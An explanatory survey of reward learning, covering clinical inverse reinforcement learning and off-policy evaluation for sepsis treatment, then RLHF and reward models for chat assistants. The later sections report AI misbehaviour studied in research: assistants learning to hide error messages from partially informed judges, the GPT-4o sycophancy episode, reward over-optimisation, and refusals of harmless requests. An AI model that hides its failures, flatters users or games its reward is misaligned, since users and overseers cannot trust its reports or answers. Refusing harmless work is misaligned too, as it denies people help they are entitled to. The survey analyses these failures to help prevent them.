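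This method assumes that the clinicians were close to optimal. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, note that this assumption often fails because expertise, hospital protocols and patients vary. Excluding patients who died doesn't solve the problem, because it keeps some patients who survived poor treatment and discards others who died despite excellent treatment.

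The method also assumes that the record contains what the doctors saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for those with high blood pressure. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors always choose the right treatment, but the database omits blood pressure.

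A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 will estimate that B's reward is higher than A's by ln(75/25), or about 1.1 points, for every patient. It will treat a quarter of the doctors' decisions as mistakes. A policy trained on this reward gives B to everyone, including the patients who need A. More records of the same kind won't help, because they will show the same split.

The records would look identical if blood pressure didn't matter and doctors really did make a mistake a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing for them to have been right. Their program fits one reward for all patients and holds it fixed. It then finds the smallest adjustment to that reward for each patient that makes the doctors' actions look nearly optimal. In the example, patients who received B need no adjustment, while those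 who received A need one of more than 1.1 points in A's favour.

In tests, the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more information. The method can't recover what is missing, and it counts real mistakes as missing information. It is most useful as a warning. If the adjustments are large, a hospital should find out what its doctors were reacting to before anyone trains a policy on its records.

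A further assumption is that one goal explains every decision. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* points out that a clinician's intent changes with the patient's condition. A doctor may first want to raise a patient's blood pressure quickly and later want to withdraw the drugs that raised it, and a single set of weights blends these two goals. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that clinical IRL infers one goal for the provider and leaves out what patients say they want. If a patient refuses a ventilator and the database doesn't record the refusal, the learner will infer that the doctor saw little value in ventilation.

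### Preferences from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues avoid assuming that doctors acted optimally by learning from discharge summaries, in which doctors describe how a hospital stay went. Their patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it partly with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

The researchers used 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. A language model read the summary of each stay and scored the patient's course from 1, for a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for survival with a good recovery. Three clinicians checked 150 summaries. The model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (0.910 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

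The language model also gave each summary a relevance rating from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about sepsis treatment. A reward model then learned from pairs of patients, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that requires a wider gap in reward when the scores are further apart. Each pair's weight is the score gap multiplied by both relevance ratings. If one patient scores 5 with a relevance of 0.9 and another scores 3 with a relevance of 0.8, the pair has a weight of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44.

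The table compares the learned reward with three engineered ones. It gives the correlation between each patient's total reward and what happened to them.

| Reward | Death in hospital | Days without organ support | Vasopressor use | Condition at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| Organ failure, lactate and survival | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
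| Early-warning score and survival | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.41 |

The learned reward reflects recovery better, which makes sense because a survival reward treats all survivors alike. But some of the correlation is built in, because the language model was instructed to consider death, lasting organ failure and where the patient went after discharge.

Tan and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward and measured how far the doctors' doses differed from the policy's. They adjusted for age, severity of illness and several other factors. For the learned reward, each standard deviation increase in disagreement was associated with 0.84 fewer days without organ support in the first week and about 1.6 times the odds of death. For the survival-only policy, the association with death was about as strong, but the association with organ support was weaker. The same pattern appeared in 4,404 patients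 from Amsterdam, though the associations were weaker.

This result could arise even if following the policy doesn't help. The more the doctors' treatment differed from the policy's, the more drugs and fluid they tended to give. They may have given more because they saw danger signs that the database doesn't contain, and those patients would have done worse anyway. Tan and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than effects.

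An advantage of engineered rewards is that doctors can read them and object to them. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, have a language model write the reward as code. The reward increases when a patient's measurements move towards normal, gives less weight to old measurements, and subtracts a penalty for each treatment. They warn against simpler rules, such as a bonus for blood pressure within a set range, because a policy could earn the bonus by giving drugs that raise blood pressure. On three intensive-care tasks, their policies scored 60% to 77% above the clinicians. Those scores come from importance weighting, which can give very inaccurate estimates on medical records.

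### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation uses records of patients treated under an old policy to estimate how patients would have fared under a new one. Importance weighting does this by giving more weight to patients whose clinicians did what the new policy recommends. For each step of a patient's treatment, it divides the new policy's probability of the recorded action by the clinicians' probability of that action, then multiplies these ratios to get the patient's weight.

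Suppose that the new policy is deterministic and that clinicians took its chosen action with probability 0.2 at each of 10 steps. A patient whose clinicians matched the policy at every step has a weight of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, and every other patient has a weight of zero. Only about one patient in 9.8 million would match, so a database of 10,000 patients has about a 0.1% chance of containing one.

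*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) avoids weights of zero by evaluating a mixture of 90% the new policy and 10% the clinicians' policy. In the example, each match now multiplies the weight by 0.92/0.2 = 4.6, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.1. A patient with one more match and one fewer mismatch than another therefore counts 46 times as much.

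The effective sample size shows how many patients really contribute:

Effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If one patient has a weight of 46 and ten have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 56²/2,126, or about 1.5, so the eleven patients provide roughly as much information as one or two.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight, which keeps the estimate within the range of recorded outcomes. But if the patient with the weight of 46 survived and the other ten died, the estimated survival rate is 82%. Sun and Tang saw the same problem in real records. On a scale where 100 means that every patient survives, policies with a small effective sample size scored close to 100, and scores fell as the effective sample size rose.

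Fitted Q evaluation avoids extreme weights by training a model to predict the new policy's return. The model must extrapolate for treatments that doctors rarely gave. Doubly robust methods start from such a model and use the weights to correct its errors. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, explain that this approach reduces the variance if the model is good.

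The results can still look more certain than they are. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested a policy on the records of 500 patients and reported that it beat clinicians by 0.214 on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. The interval accounts for chance variation in which patients were in the test set, but not for errors in the fitted models. They also capped the ratio at each step at 20, which limits extreme weights but can bias the estimate. Fitted Q evaluation also gave the policy a higher value than clinicians, but this is not independent confirmation because the doubly robust estimate used the same fitted models.

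### Results that change with the setup

Most sepsis studies divide a patient's stay into four-hour steps, following the 2018 AI Clinician study. Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 stays of up to 80 hours. An 80-hour stay has 10 eight-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps, so shorter steps mean many more ratios to multiply.

The table shows policies trained on four-hour steps and tested on records divided in different ways. The policy for each row was selected separately. The clinicians scored 94.1.

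| Step size in the test records | Weighted importance sampling | Effective sample size | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97.6 | 26 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 91.4 | 45 | 95.4 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 | 162 | 95.3 |
| 8 hours | 92.7 | 311 | 96.7 |

Two of the policies beat the clinicians and two did worse when evaluated with weighted importance sampling, but none did worse under fitted Q evaluation. A researcher who tried only one policy and one evaluation method could have reported that the learned policy was better or worse than the clinicians. Policies trained on time steps of one or two hours were the most reliable overall.

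How good a policy looks also depends on the reward used to evaluate it. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) produced 138,240 policies for ventilator settings from the records of 1,118 admissions with COVID-19. Of these, 17,182 looked good at first, but 44% of those did poorly when the researchers changed the balance between short-term goals, such as oxygen levels, and final outcomes, such as survival. Researchers whose learned reward weights have a wide margin of error should test their policies across that whole margin.

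A reward can also measure how ill patients were at the start instead of how well treatment worked. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found this in the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The main outcome was disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Suppose the reward is minus the disability score divided by 6. A program predicts each patient's score from information doctors had before treatment.

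| Patient | Predicted disability | Actual disability | Ordinary reward | Reward after subtracting the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe stroke | 4 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.17 |
| Mild stroke | 1 | 1 | −0.17 | 0 |

The ordinary reward favours whatever treatment the mild patient received, although only the severe patient did better than expected. With an ordinary reward that also penalised early deterioration, a learned policy seemed to beat doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). After Rhee subtracted the predictions, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The subtraction may also remove some of the real benefit of treatment, but Rhee's cautious estimate of that loss is 27%, which is too little to explain the 75% fall in the gain.

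Scores from discharge summaries could have the same fault. A patient who arrives with mild sepsis is likely to get low doses and a good summary, so a reward model may learn to favour low doses. Researchers could limit this by predicting each score from the patient's condition on arrival and learning from the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

### Agreement with doctors and evidence from trials

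Some studies report how often a policy agrees with clinicians. Agreement is a reasonable test of a description of clinicians' goals, since a good description should predict their decisions. But it can't show that a policy improves on those decisions, because a policy that copied them perfectly would always agree and save no additional lives.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) treats the policy's agreement with doctors near the end of a patient's stay as a sign of quality. A new training method raised this agreement from 75.0% to 86.4%, but agreement over the whole stay fell from 68.7% to 64.2%. Any benefit or harm would come from the 36% of decisions on which the policy and the doctors differ, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether those differences help.

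Once doctors see a system's recommendations, their disagreements with it can be useful. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) notes that earlier work tended to treat departures from a learned policy as clinicians' errors, and proposes treating each override as feedback on the recommendation instead. Hospitals that do this should ask doctors why they overrode the recommendation, because an unexplained override is as ambiguous as the treatment choices in the blood-pressure example.

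Yu et al. and Tan et al. tested their learned rewards only on past records. Tan et al. say that prospective validation is still necessary and suggest silent deployment, in which the system makes recommendations for current patients that their doctors don't see. This can reveal missing data and dangerous advice, but not whether patients benefit, because nobody follows the advice.

Testing whether the recommendations help patients would take a randomised trial in which some doctors see them and others don't. If 15% of patients die under usual care, as in Pei and colleagues' test data, detecting a fall to 13% with the usual 80% power would take about 4,700 patients in each group. Randomising whole hospital units would require even more patients, but it would stop doctors from applying the advice to patients in the comparison group. Researchers should choose the outcomes in advance and include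 patients' own accounts of their recovery. To find out whether learning the reward helped, they would also need a third group, whose doctors get advice from the same algorithm trained on survival alone.

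## Training chat assistants on judgements of answers

A language model can write several answers to the same question, whereas hospital records show only the treatment each patient received. A judge can therefore compare the model's answers directly before anyone relies on them. Chat assistants learn much of their style and manner from such comparisons.

Comparisons suit language models partly because people can judge many answers they couldn't write. Someone who can't explain a tax rule may still see which of two explanations is clearer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a core reason the method works and notes that it also applies to AI judges.

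The other advantage is that nobody has to model an environment. The user's prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and then the episode ends. The next prompt comes from a list and doesn't depend on the answer. This simplification fails when an assistant works through a long task with software tools, because each step affects the next.

Judges normally compare answers to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts aren't comparable, as with DriveIRL's scores for different scenes. A poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a recipe that scores 2.

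### From prompts to a trained assistant

The standard recipe follows InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022.

1. Developers take a model that can continue text and train it on example answers, so that it learns to respond to requests.
2. They gather prompts like those that users will send, and the model writes two or more answers to each.
3. Judges choose the better answer or rank them all. Some also say how much better it is, but training usually keeps only the direction.
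4. The developers add a small output layer to a copy of the model so that it gives one number per answer. This reward model learns to predict the judges' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. The assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers often repeat the last four steps because, as in the 2017 Pong experiment, judgements of old behaviour reveal little about new mistakes. Meta, for example, collected comparisons for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

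### What the training maximises

In the fifth step, the program maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is a prompt, y is the assistant's answer, and r is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the assistant gives this answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. The average of the logarithm over the assistant's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the assistant has drifted from the starting model. λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

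Suppose λ is 0.05 and an answer has 200 tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. If the assistant has become 2% more likely than the starting model to write each token, the logarithm is 200 × ln 1.02, or about 4, and the penalty is 0.2 points. Small changes in the probability of each token therefore add up over an answer. The penalty keeps the assistant's answers close to the kind that the judges saw, where the reward model is most reliable.

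The ideal result is the one from the drawer-opening example: each answer's original probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), then rescaled. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a number that depends only on x

The last number cancels when judges compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore put the logarithms straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This method, introduced in 2023, is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but it learns from a fixed set of answers instead of continually producing and scoring new ones.

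### How many comparisons, and whose

The table compares InstructGPT with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published their full recipe in 2024.

| Stage | InstructGPT | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | About 10,000 | About 1 million |
| Comparisons | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers to each of 33,000 prompts | About 1 million pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts, scored by a reward model | About 10,000 prompts, checked by a program |

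A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but they give less information than 36 separate comparisons because they share a prompt. OpenAI's reward model overfitted when these pairs were scattered through the training data, so the team processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

Most of these human judges work for data companies. According to Lambert, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks, with more of the early data than the later data likely to be thrown out. One human comparison costs about $1 to $10 or more, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than one cent.

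Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first well-documented large-scale use of AI judges. People write a list of principles, such as not encouraging violence. For each pair of answers, a language model picks the one that better fits a principle drawn at random from the list. The reward model trains on these choices as if people had made them.

Nobody outside the AI laboratories knows what share of the comparisons behind the latest assistants comes from AI judges. The laboratories still pay for human comparisons and regard them as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisier but less biased than AI judgements. Collecting more judgements reduces noise but does not remove a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Language models also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models.

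Human judges often disagree. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and errors were independent, each judge would have picked the better answer about 84% of the time. But agreement would also be 73% if everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. More judges per pair would correct the errors in the first case but only confirm the split in the second. To tell which case they are in, developers need several judgements of the same pair, with a record of who gave each one.

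### Where a program can check the answer

Developers no longer need a learned reward for tasks where a program can check the answer. The program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run tests on computer code, or check that every sentence of a poem starts with "g". Tülu 3's developers named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It became famous in 2025, after DeepSeek used long runs of it to train its R1 model to reason. R1's final training stage still used learned rewards for general requests, because no program can check, for example, whether a letter of condolence has the right tone.

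Rubrics can be used when only some qualities of a good answer can be checked objectively. One published rubric, for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and engaging language. An AI judge checks each item, and the assistant's reward depends on how many the answer meets. The number of artefacts is easy to check, but whether the language is engaging is still a subjective judgement.

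According to Lambert's summary of laboratory reports from 2026, several laboratories now train separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, using a lot of reinforcement learning, and then combine their skills in one assistant. Kimi K3 used nine experts, while DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. To combine the skills, the assistant writes an answer and an expert supplies a reward for each token. The reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability for that token to the assistant's. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the assistant gives it 0.1, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. This method passes on whatever the expert learned, including anything it learned from faults in its own reward.

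A model can also seem to learn more from a program-checked reward than it does. Some models improved on mathematics benchmarks even after training on random rewards, probably because they had already seen very similar questions and the training brought out what they knew. A useful control is to repeat the training with random rewards and see how much of the gain remains.

### Judges who see only part of the work

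Comparisons can teach an assistant to give correct answers only if the judges can tell which answers are correct. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who see only part of what happened, such as a user who reads an assistant's log but does not see the state of the computer.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. In this illustration, the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 points to the user, not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user finds out later. An empty log could mean that the assistant didn't try or that it hid a failure. The judge thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure, and so values it at 0.2 × −5 = −1.

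| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |
| Tries and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Training on this judge's comparisons teaches the assistant to hide errors. Showing errors is better for the assistant only if the judge is more than 80% sure that an empty log conceals a failure. Collecting more comparisons won't help, because the judge is already careful and wants the same thing as the user.

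Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant's work looks better because the judge overestimates it more. The opposite failure is overjustification. If a judge is too suspicious of a short log, the assistant learns to print a long one that the user doesn't want, to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that when training prefers a policy that isn't truly best, that policy must have at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that training rejects. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.

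In three of four simulated cases, a learner given the judge's exact beliefs found the best policy when ordinary training didn't, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had been set to hide errors, so the comparisons couldn't reveal how the user valued each outcome. Real judges' beliefs are also unknown and differ from person to person. A more practical remedy is to give some judges full access to the files, logs and test results, and check whether their choices differ from those of judges who see only the final answer.

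### When users approve of the wrong thing

Even a judge who sees everything may reward an answer for the wrong reason. Judges tend to favour longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, strong openings and agreement with their own views. An assistant trained on their comparisons can learn to tell people what they want to hear (sycophancy), even if nobody intends to teach it.

The clearest public example is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user said they felt like a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

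OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy back.

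Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If ratings count half as much as the main reward, the honest answer wins 1.1 to 1.0. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins 1.4 to 1.2. Only the weight on ratings has changed, so testing each reward separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company also lists other changes that may have contributed, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. It didn't publish an experiment that removed only the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret an answer, but, as with recommendation feeds, people can stay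 satisfied when they don't notice the harm.

### One reward for people who disagree

The usual method fits one reward to everyone's comparisons. Suppose 60% of people always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives short answers a reward that is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, as if everyone had the same mild preference for them.

Training then magnifies this small lead. If λ is 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by exp(0.41/0.05), or more than 3,000. An assistant that began by writing both kinds equally often would almost never write a detailed answer, although two people in five want one. A higher λ would preserve more variety but also weaken the training on points where everyone agrees.

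One alternative is to learn a reward for each person or group. This requires data that link ratings to the people who gave them, as the PRISM dataset does. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Personal rewards suit choices such as length and tone. They are riskier for facts, because ratings from a person who likes being agreed with will train the reward to favour agreement. OpenAI found that in some cases a model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse.

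Developers can also settle disagreements openly, through written principles. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that states how its assistants should behave, and Anthropic has experimented with principles written by groups from outside the company. People may still disagree, but outsiders can see from written principles which side a developer took. They can't see that choice in a single score, where it depends on who happened to do the judging.

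### When a higher score means a worse answer

All these faults matter more as training optimises the reward more strongly. Even choosing the highest-scoring of several answers can cause over-optimisation. Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 correctly, and the true quality of those answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining answer exploits a flaw in the model and scores 10, but its true quality is −5. A program samples some answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

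| Answers sampled | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |

A reward model that is right 99.9% of the time is very useful for choosing among 10 answers but harmful for choosing among 1,000. The chosen answer's score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so the score can't be used to detect the harm.

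Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in 2023. They used a stronger reward model as the standard of true quality, which let them track both curves without asking people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that optimising too hard against a weaker reward model lowered quality by this standard, both with reinforcement learning and when choosing the best of several answers. Reinforcement learning usually moves a model much further from its starting point than choosing the best answer does.

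Developers can run a similar check by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. Anthropic did this in 2022, training an assistant on one reward model and tracking its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score no longer led to gains in the second's. This check misses errors that both halves share, such as any preference for flattery in OpenAI's user ratings.

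Signs of over-optimisation in early assistants included stock phrases, repetition, hedging and constant apologies. Some assistants also refused harmless requests, such as one for help "killing" a process on Linux. Lambert argues that these refusals came more from the developers' choices about data and safety than from the training method.

Researchers have proposed many remedies. Developers can average several reward models, although models trained on the same comparisons may make the same mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes methods that retrain the reward model and others that estimate its uncertainty by checking whether a new answer resembles those in its training data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes another remedy. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable with a learned reward, so developers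 still have to use evidence other than the reward to decide when to stop training.

### Testing the reward model and the assistant

The quickest test of a reward model is whether it ranks known good answers above bad ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. In a separate set, each prompt has several correct answers, as in naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than green.

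The best of the 2025 models, a specialised reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model used as a judge, scored 79.5% overall. Newer general models may have caught up.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model picks answers.

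The benchmark was a much poorer guide for training. The team trained the same assistant with 17 different reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced about equally good assistants. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they had been built from a different model than the assistant. A developer should therefore apply a good reward model's training method to their own model instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

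Personal rewards are even harder to test this way. *Personalized RewardBench* compared its ranking of reward models with how well they worked in practice, and found a rank correlation of 0.26 when the models were used to choose the best of several answers and 0.37 when they were used for training. Two older datasets adapted for the same purpose had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14, but even 0.37 is too low to choose a reward model by.

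Developers also need to test the finished assistant. They can show people answers from the old and new versions without saying which is which, or run an A/B test and compare ratings and usage. But if the assistant has learned to seek approval too much, a test that measures approval will miss the problem. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's offline tests looked good and the users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy.

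OpenAI has since said that it will add a test for sycophancy, and that it will block a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good. A simple test of this kind asks the same factual question twice, with the user first claiming to believe the right answer and then a wrong one. An assistant that agrees both times is sycophantic, even if users like its answers.
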